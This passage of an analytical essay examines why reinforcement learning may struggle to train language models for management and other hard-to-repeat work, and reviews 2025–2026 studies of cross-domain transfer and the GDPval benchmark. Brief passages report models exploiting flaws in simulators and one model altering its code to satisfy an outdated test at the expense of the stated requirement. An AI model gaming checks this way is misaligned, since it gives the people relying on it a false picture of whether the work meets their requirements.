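Present methods also don't allow a model to use the archive as practice. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (Millidge, 2026) describes how sensitive reinforcement learning on language models is to where the attempts come from. Training can stall or become unstable if the attempts come from a slightly older version of the model. Even tiny numerical differences between the software that generates the attempts and the software that trains on them can make training collapse. Human managers' decisions are much further from the model's own behaviour than an older version's attempts are. A developer could train a model to predict the archive, as in pretraining, but this wouldn't give the model practice at managing.

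### Work that nobody can repeat

Models have improved at using websites more slowly than at coding, even though it is easy to check whether a model has ordered the right item from a website. Patel thinks an underrated reason is that live websites aren't replayable, and concludes that a task has to be replayable as well as verifiable.

He expects good copies of common applications to solve this for computer use, but not for winning an election, winning a court case or founding a company. Someone can check the result in each of these cases, but the attempt has to happen in the real world and the result may take months or years. Nobody can repeat the attempt a thousand times with slightly different actions to find out which ones mattered. Patel points out that learning without resets in a changing world is a known open problem in reinforcement learning.

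Reed's argument is about missing records and Patel's is about missing repetitions, and a kind of work can lack one without lacking the other.

| Work | Public record of people doing it | Repeatable from the same starting point? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing software bugs | Extensive | Yes |
| Playing Dominion | Mostly advice, according to Reed | Yes, in software |
| Arguing a court case | Often filings and judgments | No |
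| Running a company | Some, but most is private | No |

A model could therefore learn more about litigation from public text than Patel's list suggests, although it couldn't argue the same case twice before the same judge. His example of a profitable day's trading is also mixed, because a developer can test small trades against last year's prices, but a large trade would have changed those prices.

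Patel also draws on a remark by Amodei, who told him that a model trained on short contexts may do worse with long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that practice on short tasks doesn't necessarily carry over to long ones. He says he may be reading too much into the remark, and he probably is, because Amodei was talking about how much text a model handles at once, which is a different problem from planning for two years.

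AI researchers can often avoid expensive attempts. Greenblatt told Patel that developers can always train smaller models and so run more rounds of experiments. In business, small-scale practice helps only up to a point. Someone running a market stall can learn about customers and see results every evening, but a stall has no board of directors and no divisions competing for the same budget.

### A thousand programs and a thousand companies

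A worked example with illustrative numbers shows how much the lack of repetition hinders learning. Suppose a model succeeds in a fifth of its attempts at a one-hour coding task, and also in a fifth of its attempts to start a company that is profitable after two years. Each company needs $1 million in capital. The developer can run 1,000 attempts at once, and updating the model takes no time.

| | One-hour coding task | Company judged after two years |
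|---|---|---|
| Time for 1,000 attempts in parallel | 1 hour | 2 years |
| Time for 1,000 attempts in sequence | About 6 weeks | 2,000 years |
| Rounds of 1,000 completed in two years | About 17,500 | 1 |
| Attempts completed in two years | About 17.5 million | 1,000 |
| Capital for each round | None | $1 billion |

After one round, the developer has 200 successes and 800 failures in both cases. In the coding case, the updated model makes its next thousand attempts an hour later. In the company case, the developer has spent two years and a billion dollars on one update. Ten updates would take twenty years, and the market the first companies entered would have changed by then.

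The company results would also be harder to learn from. GRPO's comparison with the group average is fair for a coding task because every attempt starts from the same state. A thousand companies can't all start from the same state. They would take customers from one another if they all sold the same product in the same country, and if they sold different products in different places, some would succeed because of the product or the place.

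Suppose these problems were solved and the developer wanted to test whether a strategy raises the chance of success from 20% to 25%. If 500 companies used the strategy and 500 did not, the expected difference would be 5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.6. Even a billion-dollar experiment might miss an improvement that any founder would want. Chance affects the coding results just as much, but the developer can repeat a coding experiment within hours.

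All of this assumes that the model learns only from the final result. A real company produces sales figures every week, and a good founder would not ignore them for two years.

### How much a pass or a fail can teach

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord estimates how little information a final result contains. He measures it in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

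In pretraining, the model gets a correction on every token. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, each correction can carry at most about 16 bits of information. Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of the training, because a trained model can already predict much of what comes next. As a check, he assumes GPT-4 has about 10¹² weights, which can store about 3 × 10¹³ bits, and was trained on about 10¹³ tokens. That also gives about 3 bits of storage per token.

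In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail check, the model gets at most one bit of information at the end of each attempt. Reasoning models often write more than 10,000 tokens on a hard mathematics problem, so they get less than 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person an hour or two, Ord guesses that an attempt takes about a million tokens, which would lower the limit to one bit per million tokens. He concludes that the shift to reinforcement learning reduces the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

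Even one bit is a maximum. If the model succeeds with probability p, the result contains on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This equals 1 when p is 0.5 and falls to about 0.08 when p is 0.01, because a failure that everybody expected contains almost no news. Patel made the same point in an exchange that followed Ord's essay. In the company example, where p is 0.2, each round yields at most about 720 bits. If the model writes a million tokens a day for each company, that is one bit for roughly every billion tokens.

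Millidge's essay is a reply to this way of counting. He used to agree with Ord, but was puzzled that reinforcement learning works so well. It often produces strong gains within ten updates, and can take a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance within a few hundred to a few thousand. He argues that this is because most of the information in pretraining is irrelevant to any particular task. For example, a model learning to fix a bug gains more from knowing that a fix worked than from knowing which word someone used in the middle of a web page, which rarely helps. As evidence, he notes that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts, token by token, extracts far more bits from those attempts than reinforcement learning does, yet works less well.

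This shows that bits per token is a poor measure of useful learning. Ord had partly anticipated the objection, writing that the value of information depends on what it is about. In his later essay, Patel accepts that learning fewer bits may even be an advantage, since the model changes only as much as it has to and is less likely to forget other things.

But Millidge's account gives little reason for optimism about training an AI to run companies. Ten updates is very few for a coding task, but it would take twenty years if each update meant waiting two years to judge a company's results. He also agrees with Patel that reinforcement learning works only when the model can already almost do the task. To get the model to that point, developers add a stage called mid-training, in which it learns to predict data similar to the behaviour they want. For management, that data would be records of managing,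 so Millidge's defence of reinforcement learning makes the missing data Reed describes more important.

Another reply, from the researcher Daniel Paleka, is that reinforcement learning trains a model on its own best guesses instead of other people's text, so the model gets feedback on mistakes it actually makes (summarised by Nottingham in *why don’t we explicitly train models to be good at generalization?*). This is an advantage wherever the model can make those mistakes without much expense or harm.

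Developers can also reward intermediate steps. Ord mentions partial credit, although he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a more detailed score. Patel describes self-distillation, in which the model at the end of a long session acts as a teacher for a copy without that experience. Training compares their predictions at every token, so it needs no final verdict, but the model must have learned the right things during the session. People seem to have a better source of feedback. Nottingham quotes the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, who says that a teenager learning to drive immediately senses how badly it is going and doesn't need a teacher to point it out.

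For a company, intermediate rewards might be monthly revenue, customer complaints or staff turnover. These would greatly shorten the two-year wait, but Goodhart's law would apply again. A chief executive judged on monthly profit, for example, can cut maintenance and appear to do well until the machines break. Experienced managers have learned which early signs to trust, and a developer needs that knowledge to reward the right ones.

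Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* gives separate evidence, which doesn't depend on counting bits, that reinforcement learning takes a lot of computing. Ord finds, from results OpenAI published for its reasoning models, that matching the gain from giving a model 100 times more computing when it answers typically takes 10,000 times more computing in reinforcement learning. Low information per attempt can't fully explain this. If every attempt were equally uninformative, training would take more computing throughout, but each tenfold increase would still bring the same gain. The finding is about tasks that are easy to repeat, and the problem is presumably worse for work that is hard to repeat.

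### What nobody can know until people act

Reed has two reasons for thinking that simulation can't replace real practice. One is that AI researchers in a data centre couldn't tell whether a simulation of unfamiliar work was any good. He reports that the people who maintain software projects would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automated graders accept. Practice tasks in coding are about as close to the real work as in any field, so a test of running a restaurant would probably be much less accurate.

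Reed's more fundamental reason comes from economics, and he calls it Hayekian, after the economist Friedrich Hayek. Suppose a firm is thinking of charging $40 for a kind of product nobody has sold before. Customers haven't yet had to choose between it and the alternatives, and the firm's main rival hasn't decided whether to cut its own prices. A better survey wouldn't uncover all these facts, because some don't exist until people act. A simulator built before the launch could only contain guesses about them. Reed was later told that Ludwig von Mises had made the point before Hayek, in an essay on why socialist planners couldn't calculate without markets. He also says he isn't sure he fully understands it.

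He illustrates the problem with Twilight Imperium, a strategy board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning before each game, but by about the fifth minute his plans have almost no connection with what is happening, because his opponents have plans of their own. As with Dominion, a program could learn how opponents tend to respond by playing against itself. But the game's rules limit what opponents can do, while a company's rivals can do things nobody listed in advance, such as buying its only supplier.

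The Hayekian point applies to people too. A human chief executive doesn't know how customers will react to the $40 price either. She makes a guess, watches what happens and changes course. If the information doesn't exist yet, even competent managers have to work without it. The point therefore shows that even a superintelligent AI couldn't work out a perfect plan in advance, and would have to try things and wait for the results. It doesn't show that an AI needs a large amount of data from a business before it can run one.

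It also makes simulated practice risky, because a model that practises against simulated customers for a million rounds will get very good at exploiting whatever their designer got wrong. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, two reinforcement learning researchers raise a more general version of this worry. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator or any agent, so an agent has to keep updating its picture of it. They call synthetic data "a big mistake", though they have an interest in the claim because they have founded a company to build agents that learn continuously. A simulator can also be useful without being complete. Pilots learn how to handle an engine failure in flight simulators that leave out almost everything about the world. But this is possible because engineers understand how aircraft behave much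 better than anyone understands how customers do.

### Whether a fast learner needs data before it arrives

Reed considers whether automated researchers could build an AI that learns so quickly that it needs no preparation. He doubts that they could do this in isolation, because they would not have a varied set of real problems on which to compare learning algorithms, as he says evolution did.

Forethought draws the opposite lesson from evolution, which produced a general learner without testing for transfer. AI companies could test for it, and their own AI research would give them one complicated real job to test on. This answers Reed's claim that the researchers would have nothing real to test on, but it doesn't establish that the problems they have are varied enough. Human ancestors learned among other people, with scarce food and no second attempts, and a collection of digital tasks may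 lack whatever made those conditions such good preparation.

Nottingham's proposal, which falls in between, is to train models explicitly to learn, by having them practise many different learning tasks until they can pick up a new one from a few examples. Researchers call this meta-learning. Nottingham doesn't expect it to work far outside the range of tasks used in training, but thinks it could work across economically productive tasks if that range included them. At NeurIPS 2025, a major machine learning conference, Nottingham found hardly any research that tried this, and suspects that AI companies are doing it privately.

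If somebody builds an AI that learns quickly, the third premise stops applying once the AI starts work. At TSMC, for example, it would have machine logs, defect reports and colleagues to ask. Reed's conclusion would still be literally true, because the data would have come from deployment, but it would matter much less if the AI could learn a job in a month. Reed doesn't estimate how long deployment would have to last, and Forethought's guess of about a year for competitive industries assumes a very efficient learner and companies that cooperate. The practical disagreement is about how much data each new job takes, which neither side has measured for the kind of AI it has in mind.

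Data from before the AI starts the job would still matter where the first important decision is expensive and hard to reverse. A process engineer can watch for months and then test a change on a few wafers. But a new chief executive who has to decide within weeks whether to sell half the company learns whether it was a mistake only after the sale, too late for fast learning to help. An AI in that position would have to rely on what it already knew and on what it could get from the company's records and staff.

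Boards usually appoint executives who have already made many smaller decisions. An AI company could do the same, starting its AI as an assistant and giving it larger decisions as its record improved. This would take time, since even a very fast learner has to wait for the results of a decision. Unlike a person, though, the AI could work in a thousand firms at once and collect a thousand years of experience in a year. Pooling that experience would require the firms' permission, and Forethought notes that AI companies currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data.

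## Experiments that train in one domain and test in another

How much data a model needs to learn a new job depends partly on how much it has learned elsewhere, and researchers can measure this on a small scale. They test a model on several kinds of task, train it further on only one of them, and see whether its scores rise on the others. The main studies look for transfer from mathematics to law and medicine, from customer support to other software, and from office work to programming. None of them tests a model on the work of a chip plant or a company.

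### From mathematics to law, finance and medicine

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, started from a small open model with 1.5 billion weights, which had already learned to imitate the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. They trained three copies of it with GRPO, the method described earlier, and gave each copy 40,000 problems of one kind. One copy practised mathematics, another programming, and the last a mixture of questions from other subjects, which the paper calls knowledge-intensive reasoning. The team removed training problems that overlapped with its tests, then ran each copy on 16 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Some of the scores, in per cent:

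| Test | Subject | Before | After mathematics | After programming | After knowledge questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 74.7 | 78.9 | 70.0 | 75.7 |
| MATH-500 | Harder mathematics | 84.2 | 87.1 | 84.7 | 85.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 17.5 | 20.3 | 15.8 | 18.3 |
| BigCodeBench | Programming | 11.2 | 10.9 | 25.3 | 10.0 |
| MedQA | Medicine | 26.1 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.1 |
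| LegalBench | Law | 58.6 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 58.4 |
| FinBench | Finance | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |

Practice in mathematics raised scores on all four mathematics tests and six of the seven programming tests, though some rose only slightly. It made no difference in law and lowered the finance score by seven points. Overall, the model's score fell by 1.8 percentage points outside mathematics and rose by 3.1 in mathematics.

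Hu and colleagues conclude that gains spread between subjects that call for similar reasoning. To check this, they had one language model solve a sample of the test problems and another label each step of the solutions as planning, calculating, verifying and so on. They compared the mix of steps in each subject, using a distance measure that is zero when two mixes are identical. The distance was 0.18 between mathematics and programming, 0.29 between mathematics and the knowledge subjects, and 0.69 between programming and the knowledge subjects.

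The last column of the table gives reason to doubt that this is the whole explanation. Practice on knowledge questions also lowered the scores in medicine and finance. All three copies got worse at FinBench, so the drop isn't evidence that mathematics in particular fails to carry over to finance. Hu and colleagues suggest that knowledge subjects are too different from one another for practice in one to help with another. It's also possible that such a small model holds few facts about finance or medicine, and that this kind of training can't add the missing ones.

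The same paper compares 18 published models with the models their developers started from. After the additional training, the 18 models scored an average of 2.9 points higher in the subjects it covered and 3.2 points lower in other subjects. Results varied widely around these averages. Changes in the other subjects ranged from a loss of 28 points to a gain of 24, and eight of the 18 models got worse even in the subjects covered by the training.

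Some of the changes are also too large to be changes in reasoning. One model trained on mathematics and code fell from 64% to 7% on TabFact, which asks whether a statement about a table is true or false. Guessing would get about half right, so the model had probably stopped giving its answers in a form the grading program could read. Another model, trained only on code, rose from 4% to 65% on the same test, presumably because it had started giving answers in a readable form. The experiment with three copies is better evidence, because its starting model already did so.

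More training in one subject didn't improve results in the others. Hu and colleagues trained a model on mathematics and tested it every 100 updates. After 100 updates, the model had gained 1.7 points in mathematics and lost 0.3 in other subjects, and after 1,200 it had gained 4.7 and lost 1.5.

A long run on one subject doesn't test Amodei's prediction, though, because the prediction is about broad training. The paper comes closer with a copy trained on about 13,000 problems of each of three kinds. Compared with the starting model, it gained 1.9 points in programming but lost 2.2 in the knowledge subjects and 3.6 in mathematics. Three kinds of exam question are not much breadth, and the mathematics scores are suspiciously unstable. Two models that trained on the mathematics problems once score 87.1% and 72.6% on MATH-500. Whatever caused that gap could also explain why the mixed model did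 badly.

### Copying solutions and finding them

A second group found much more transfer from mathematics. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open models that were good at mathematics. Some had also improved at other tasks and some had got worse, and the training method was a better predictor of this than the model's size or family. Models trained with reinforcement learning usually kept or improved their other abilities, while models trained with supervised fine-tuning often lost some of them. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to predict complete solutions written by someone else, much as it predicts text in pretraining.

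Because the models differed in many other ways, the team ran a controlled comparison. It trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion weights that had only been pretrained, on the same set of mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate solutions that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, had written and that reached the right answer. The other worked out its own solutions and was trained through GRPO, with only its final answers checked.

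| Test | What it covers | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of four tests | Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA | Healthcare exams | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
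| CoQA | Questions in a conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

Both copies became much better at mathematics. The copy trained by imitation got worse at programming and far worse at following instructions, while the one that found its own solutions improved on every test in the table.

To compare models, Huan and colleagues define a transferability index. For each group of tests they average the relative gain,

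ΔR = average of (score after − score before) / score before,

and then divide the result for the other tests by the result for mathematics:

TI = 100 × ΔR(other) / ΔR(mathematics).

For the copy trained by reinforcement learning, the index for other reasoning tests is 79.6, which seems to mean that about four fifths of the gain carried over. Nearly all of that comes from ACPBench, where the starting score was so low that a 55-point rise is a relative gain of more than 500%. Without ACPBench, the same formula gives an index of about 15. Part of the rise on ACPBench may also come from learning how to answer, because a model fresh from pretraining often fails to answer in the way a test requires. The gain on healthcare exams was only 2.6 points, which is closer to what Hu and colleagues found than the index suggests.

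The difference between the two methods is harder to dismiss, because both started from the same model and were judged on the same tests. A model that imitates has to match its teacher's wording as well as its reasoning, so training changes a lot that has nothing to do with mathematics. Reinforcement learning only makes some of the model's own outputs more likely than others. Huan and colleagues found that it shifted the model's next-token probabilities much less than imitation did, and that it mostly affected connectives such as "But" and "So". They also measured the average shift in the model's internal representations, which on mathematics was 8.5 after reinforcement learning and 19.2 after imitation. On the non-reasoning tests, where the two copies' scores differ most, the shifts were nearly equal, at 36.9 and 38.2, so this measure doesn't explain the damage.

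This matters for Forethought's idea of recording people at work, because the obvious way to train on such recordings is to imitate them. The experiment suggests that a model trained this way could learn the recorded job but become worse at other things. It doesn't show that this has to happen. Developers can mix in other training data, and in a study of office tasks, training that began with imitation still led to gains on outside tests.

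### From office work to programming

Most jobs require someone to find information, act on it and deal with the consequences, rather than answer a single question, as in an exam. An agent is a model that works this way, using software tools over many steps. In three studies, Surge AI trained agents in one setting and tested them in another. The company sells training data and environments to AI developers, so it benefits if customers believe that tasks written by its experts teach general skills. The papers disclose many of their weaknesses, but a team with no financial interest in the results should repeat the experiments.

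In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) built a simulated online shop for computer parts, with more than 2,500 records of customers, orders, products and company policies. The model works in customer support and has 23 tools for searching and changing these records. In one task, it has to find out whether a customer can still return a computer. The order record shows that the computer has arrived but not when, so the model has to find the delivery date in the shipping records. Experts wrote a list of criteria for each task, and a language model checks the final response against them. The reward is the share of criteria met.

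The team trained GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion weights, on 1,000 of these tasks and kept back 150. The share of held-out tasks on which the model met every criterion rose from 25.37% to 36.76%. The held-out tasks come from the same shop and use the same tools, so this is near transfer at most. On outside tests, the gains were smaller:

- 7.4 points on the retail part of τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service at a different shop
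- 4.5 points on a test of calling several software functions at once
- 6.8 points on Toolathlon, a set of 108 long tasks across 32 applications

Of these tests, Toolathlon is the least like the training domain, since its tasks include marking coursework and managing servers. Surge AI reports that the number of tasks the model solved in all three runs rose from 10 to 19 after training. The model did best at data analysis, finance, forms and documents, and still struggled with monitoring computer systems. The gains were broadest on tasks that resembled work in the shop, such as collecting data in several steps and applying rules to it.

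The office study's test tasks were further from its training tasks. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model with 122 billion weights, on 363 tasks involving spreadsheets, documents, calendars, web research and similar work, but no software engineering. A successful attempt usually took 30 to 40 rounds of tool use.

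Before training, the model fully completed only 16.8% of these tasks at least once in four attempts, so pass-or-fail rewards would have taught it very little. The team first had it imitate 3,000 successful attempts by a stronger model, Kimi K2.6, and then used reinforcement learning with partial credit. The team then compared the finished model with the original.

| Test | Before | After | Gain |
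|---|---|---|---|
| 40 held-out office tasks | 10.0 | 27.5 | 17.5 |
| Toolathlon (long tasks in many applications) | 22.2 | 31.8 | 9.6 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 54.8 | 60.1 | 5.3 |
| BFCL-V4 (calling software functions) | 55.7 | 59.2 | 3.5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real code) | 20.5 | 26.3 | 5.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) | 44.9 | 47.7 | 2.8 |

The most notable gain is on SWE-Bench Pro, where the model solved about 42 more of 731 programming tasks after training on office work. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on the same model, reports 77 tasks that only the trained model solved, which implies that it failed about 35 that the original had solved. That imbalance is unlikely to come from luck on individual tasks, but the team did only one training run at this scale, and a second might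 turn out differently. The gain on Terminal-Bench 2 is two or three tasks out of about 90.

Office work and programming are more alike in this experiment than they sound. The training tasks included typing commands in a terminal, which is also how the model edits and tests code. The largest gain outside the training domain was on Toolathlon, which shares some tools with the training tasks. Toolathlon results also influenced the team's choice of starting model.

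The reward also guaranteed a minimum score for effort. An attempt that met none of the criteria could still earn 0.40 by making six tool calls, using enough different tools and ending normally. This rewarded the model for not giving up, which helps on almost any long task. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that this may account for some of the improvement in Toolathlon's office category, where the original model had scored zero.

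The office papers also don't show what the same effort would have achieved with programming tasks. In a later paper from the company, *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained a much stronger model, Kimi K2.7 Code, which has about a trillion weights, on 1,700 coding tasks. Its score on SWE-Bench Pro rose by 4.7 points, from 60.1% to 64.8%. The gain from the office tasks was larger, but the two can't be compared directly because a model that already solves 60% has fewer easy improvements left than one that solves 20%. The largest gain was on SWE-Marathon, which involves building complete software systems over several hours. The model went from one success in 20 to five, although none of its training tasks were that long.

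### Knowledge and working habits

Office tasks contain no facts about the structure of a code repository, so something else must explain the gain in programming. To find the cause, Ritchie and colleagues compared how the model worked on the 731 programming tasks before and after training. It looked things up about as often as before, but the share of repeated material in what it read fell from 22.5% to 14.3%. Its changes added an average of 112 lines, down from 416. It ran a formal test in 73.3% of attempts, up from 37.5%.

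The original model also made the same mistakes in both kinds of work. In a programming task, it had to write code that kept certain control characters. It did so, then found an old test that expected them to be removed and changed its code to pass the test. In an office task, it had to plan a student's courses and correctly ruled one out as too elementary, but later added that course while fixing an overloaded term. The trained model kept to the original requirement in both cases.

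Training in one domain can give a model facts or know-how about another. It can also build working habits that help the model use what it already knows, such as keeping an early instruction in mind or checking a result before relying on it. These habits can transfer widely because they help with almost every long task, while knowledge can transfer only between domains that share it. Surge AI compares the model to a junior engineer who spends a year planning weddings and comes back better at reviewing code. The comparison is apt, but the engineer already knew how to program and didn't learn it from planning weddings.

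The coding experiment supports this account. When Kimi K2.7 Code failed a task in DeepSWE, a test that asks for new features in existing software, its median attempt still passed 86% of the checks for the requested feature. In one task with 20 requirements, the model built nearly everything correctly but put two functions in the wrong place, so it failed 16 of 137 checks. After training, it put them in the right place. Mehta and colleagues conclude that what transferred was "a way of finishing work".

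Their reward taught this fairly directly. It was the share of requested checks that passed, and it dropped to zero if the model broke anything that had worked before. Partial credit also reduced a problem with GRPO, which learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same reward. If each of eight attempts passes with probability q, the chance that all eight pass or all eight fail is

q⁸ + (1 − q)⁸,

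or 43% when q is 0.1 and 66% when q is 0.05. With partial credit, the program can still rank eight failures by how nearly they succeeded, so a model that forgets one requirement scores better than one that forgets five.

The small amount of training also suggests that the model learned habits. The run used about 14,000 rollouts. By Ord's count, a pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, so 14,000 would carry less than two kilobytes. Partial credit can carry more, but probably not enough to teach the model a new field. That could still be enough to make the model check its work more often, if it already knew how.

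The same distinction helps explain an odd result from Hu and colleagues. When they repeated their mathematics training with a different small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, its score in medicine rose from 20.1% to 53.5%. The mathematics problems can't have taught it medicine, so it must already have had much of the knowledge and become better at working out an answer, or at giving one that the program could grade. The same training lowered its score on basic Python problems from 56.1% to 39.5%. Mathematics training thus helped this model with medicine and hurt it on at least one kind of programming, the reverse of what happened with the first model.

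The evidence that habits explain the gain is still indirect. Ritchie and colleagues closely read only the tasks that the trained model solved and the original did not. They used another AI model to find where the attempts diverged, then checked its reports themselves. They call their explanation a hypothesis and allow that greater persistence or better tool use could account for part of the gain. Those alternatives would support much the same conclusion about new jobs, because persistence is also a way of working rather than a fact about programming.

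Suppose a model starts work at a chip plant where the yield has fallen. With good habits, it would check that the defect log covers every wafer before calculating an average, and it would avoid fixing one product by spoiling another. But it wouldn't know from those habits whether a slight drift in pressure on one machine matters, which only that plant's engineers may know. Training elsewhere could therefore make the model much better at using the plant's records and staff, as Greenblatt expects, but it would still need them.

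Programming was also an unusually favourable domain for testing whether habits transfer, because models learn a great deal about code in pretraining, and an agent that becomes more careful therefore has plenty of knowledge to apply. An experiment that trained on office tasks and tested on work with little public documentation would provide better evidence about whether habits transfer to running a plant or a company.

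### Why the studies seem to disagree

The results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them if we separate knowledge from habits. Many of the tests on which Hu and colleagues found no gain require some knowledge of law, finance or medicine. The agent tests mostly give the model access to the information it needs and measure whether it can find and use it. A model could easily improve on the agent tests without improving on the knowledge tests.

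The starting models also matter. In their main experiment, Hu and colleagues used a model that had already learned from a large reasoning model, so it had probably picked up many of the habits that practice in mathematics encourages. Huan and colleagues started from a model that had only been pretrained, which had far more to gain from learning to work through a problem at all. Their model improved by 26 points in mathematics, compared with 3 for the model used by Hu and colleagues.

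People also disagree about what counts as a new domain. Office work and programming are far apart if domains are compared by subject, while mathematics and finance look related. The order changes if domains are compared by what the model has to do. Office and coding agents both read files, run commands, and revise a plan when something unexpected turns up, so spreadsheets and code are closer than the job titles suggest. By the same measure, some work in a chip plant could be close too, such as reading a month of machine logs, which is much like other work with data. Other parts could be far, such as judging by eye whether a stain on a wafer matters.

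The studies also differ on which environments teach the most. The Corecraft paper credits its gains to quality, diversity and realism, though it doesn't vary any of them. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) compares training in four simulated environments and finds that performance elsewhere held up worst after training in ALFWorld, which imitates realistic household tasks. Results were better after training in environments that show the model more information and require longer plans, such as Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse. Four environments are too few to separate these possible causes, and Ritchie and colleagues point out that the role of longer plans is only a correlation. But if the finding holds, developers could teach useful habits with artificial puzzles, without building a convincing replica of every workplace.

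### What small models can show about frontier ones

The evidence isn't good enough to say that small models fail to generalise and large ones succeed. Hu and colleagues compare smaller and larger versions of several models and see no clear sign that size improves transfer, but their comparison includes few model families, and in one of them the larger version comes from a different starting model. A model doesn't have to be huge to benefit from training in other domains, though. In *CrossEnv* (2026), models of three sizes trained on computer-generated tasks from several environments, and each matched or beat its starting model on every outside test. The version with 8 billion weights rose from 1.7% to 10.8% on a planning test and from 7.0% to 14.0% on one that involves coordinating services.

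Even so, a failure to transfer in a small model is weak evidence about a frontier model. Small models have less knowledge that better habits could put to use. They also get much less practice. Each copy in the main experiment by Hu and colleagues trained on 40,000 problems, so even 16 attempts at each would make only 640,000 rollouts, compared with more than 100 million for Beam. Most of the experiments also use one family of tasks, whereas Zarov and colleagues used 147 environments. If transfer appears only after very broad training, experiments this narrow would miss it.

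Experiments on small models can also overstate how much transfer to expect at the frontier. A model that runs a formal test in little more than a third of its programming attempts can improve a lot just by testing more often. A model that already tests its work, reads every requirement and keeps going until it has finished has less to gain from practising those habits. Its remaining failures are more likely to come from things it doesn't know. The gains of Kimi K2.7 Code show that a strong open model of 2026 still had bad habits to correct, but not how long such gains will last.

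None of these experiments varies the number of environments while holding total training constant, so they don't test Amodei's prediction directly. Ritchie and colleagues cite earlier research in which models generalised better when trained on more kinds of task, not simply on more examples of each. That supports his prediction, but the research was mostly about training models to follow instructions, which is very different from doing a job.

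Greenblatt's argument and the one about escape velocity depend on how quickly a model learns something new after broad training, but these studies report how well it performs in a new domain before any training there. Broad training might not improve a model's initial score in that domain but still let it learn twice as fast. To measure the effect on learning speed, researchers could train one copy of a model on a hundred environments, leave another as it was, and then train both in the same unfamiliar domain. They could then compare how many attempts each copy needed to reach a given score.

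## Tests of frontier models on work they may not have been trained for

The researchers in those experiments chose the training tasks, so they knew which domains were new to the model. Outsiders don't know this about a frontier model. If the model scores well on insurance assessments, they can't tell from the score whether it improved through practice on other tasks, its developer paid insurance assessors to write hundreds of exercises, or it had already seen the test.

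### Telling transfer from targeted training

A model can't have memorised the answers to a test that is newer than the model or that the test's makers keep private, but it may have been trained on similar tasks, which is the more likely problem. A model trained on a thousand invented insurance claims will do better on a new claim, even one that has never been published.

Fields in which nobody sells training data would be a better test, but there are fewer of them than one might expect. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) summarises an essay by Julián Posada, a Yale researcher who spent six years interviewing data workers. He says that companies that once hired low-paid workers to label pictures now recruit doctors, lawyers and people with doctorates. Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, advertises up to $180 an hour for American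 doctors to evaluate AI answers. Cardiologists invent complex heart cases, review AI-written reports and rank the AI's responses. Another company, Mercor, claims to have more than 30,000 experts. Good results in medicine or law are therefore weak evidence that a frontier model can do work it was not trained for.

Process engineering at TSMC is a better candidate, because few people do it and their employer guards what they know. That secrecy keeps the data off the market, but it also prevents outsiders from writing a realistic test. Most available tests cover work for which developers could also buy training data.

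Developers sometimes say that a model gained a skill without targeted training. Anthropic said this about the cybersecurity skills of its Mythos Preview model, which it attributed to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Such statements are useful, but outsiders can't check them, and their meaning depends heavily on what the company counts as targeted training.

Failures are easier to interpret than successes. If a model fails at a kind of work despite having suitable tools and enough time, transfer from its other training and any targeted training it had together weren't enough.

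### GDPval

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) has 1,320 tasks from 44 computer-based occupations that account for a lot of the wages in nine large sectors of the American economy. People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks. Each consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or design file. The average task takes an expert about seven hours.

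The team used 220 of the tasks for the main results. Experts in each occupation compared unlabeled work from the models and from a human expert, taking more than an hour per comparison on average. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert's work in 47.6% of comparisons. This result dates from October 2025 and is now useful mainly as a baseline, because models have improved a great deal since then.

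The grading was careful but not very precise. Two experts agreed 71% of the time. They could sometimes have guessed which company's model they were grading. For example, Claude's outputs were often in the first person, and Grok's occasionally included the name "Grok".

When experts preferred the human's work, the most common reason was that the model hadn't fully followed the instructions. GPT-5 lost mainly because of bad formatting, so the team wrote a prompt that told it to check its work, partly by converting its files to images and looking at them. The share of attempts in which it inspected the images rose from 15% to 97%, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. The prompt was general and taught the model nothing about any occupation, so at least part of the shortfall came from poor working habits, similar to those that Surge AI's training on office tasks seems to have improved.

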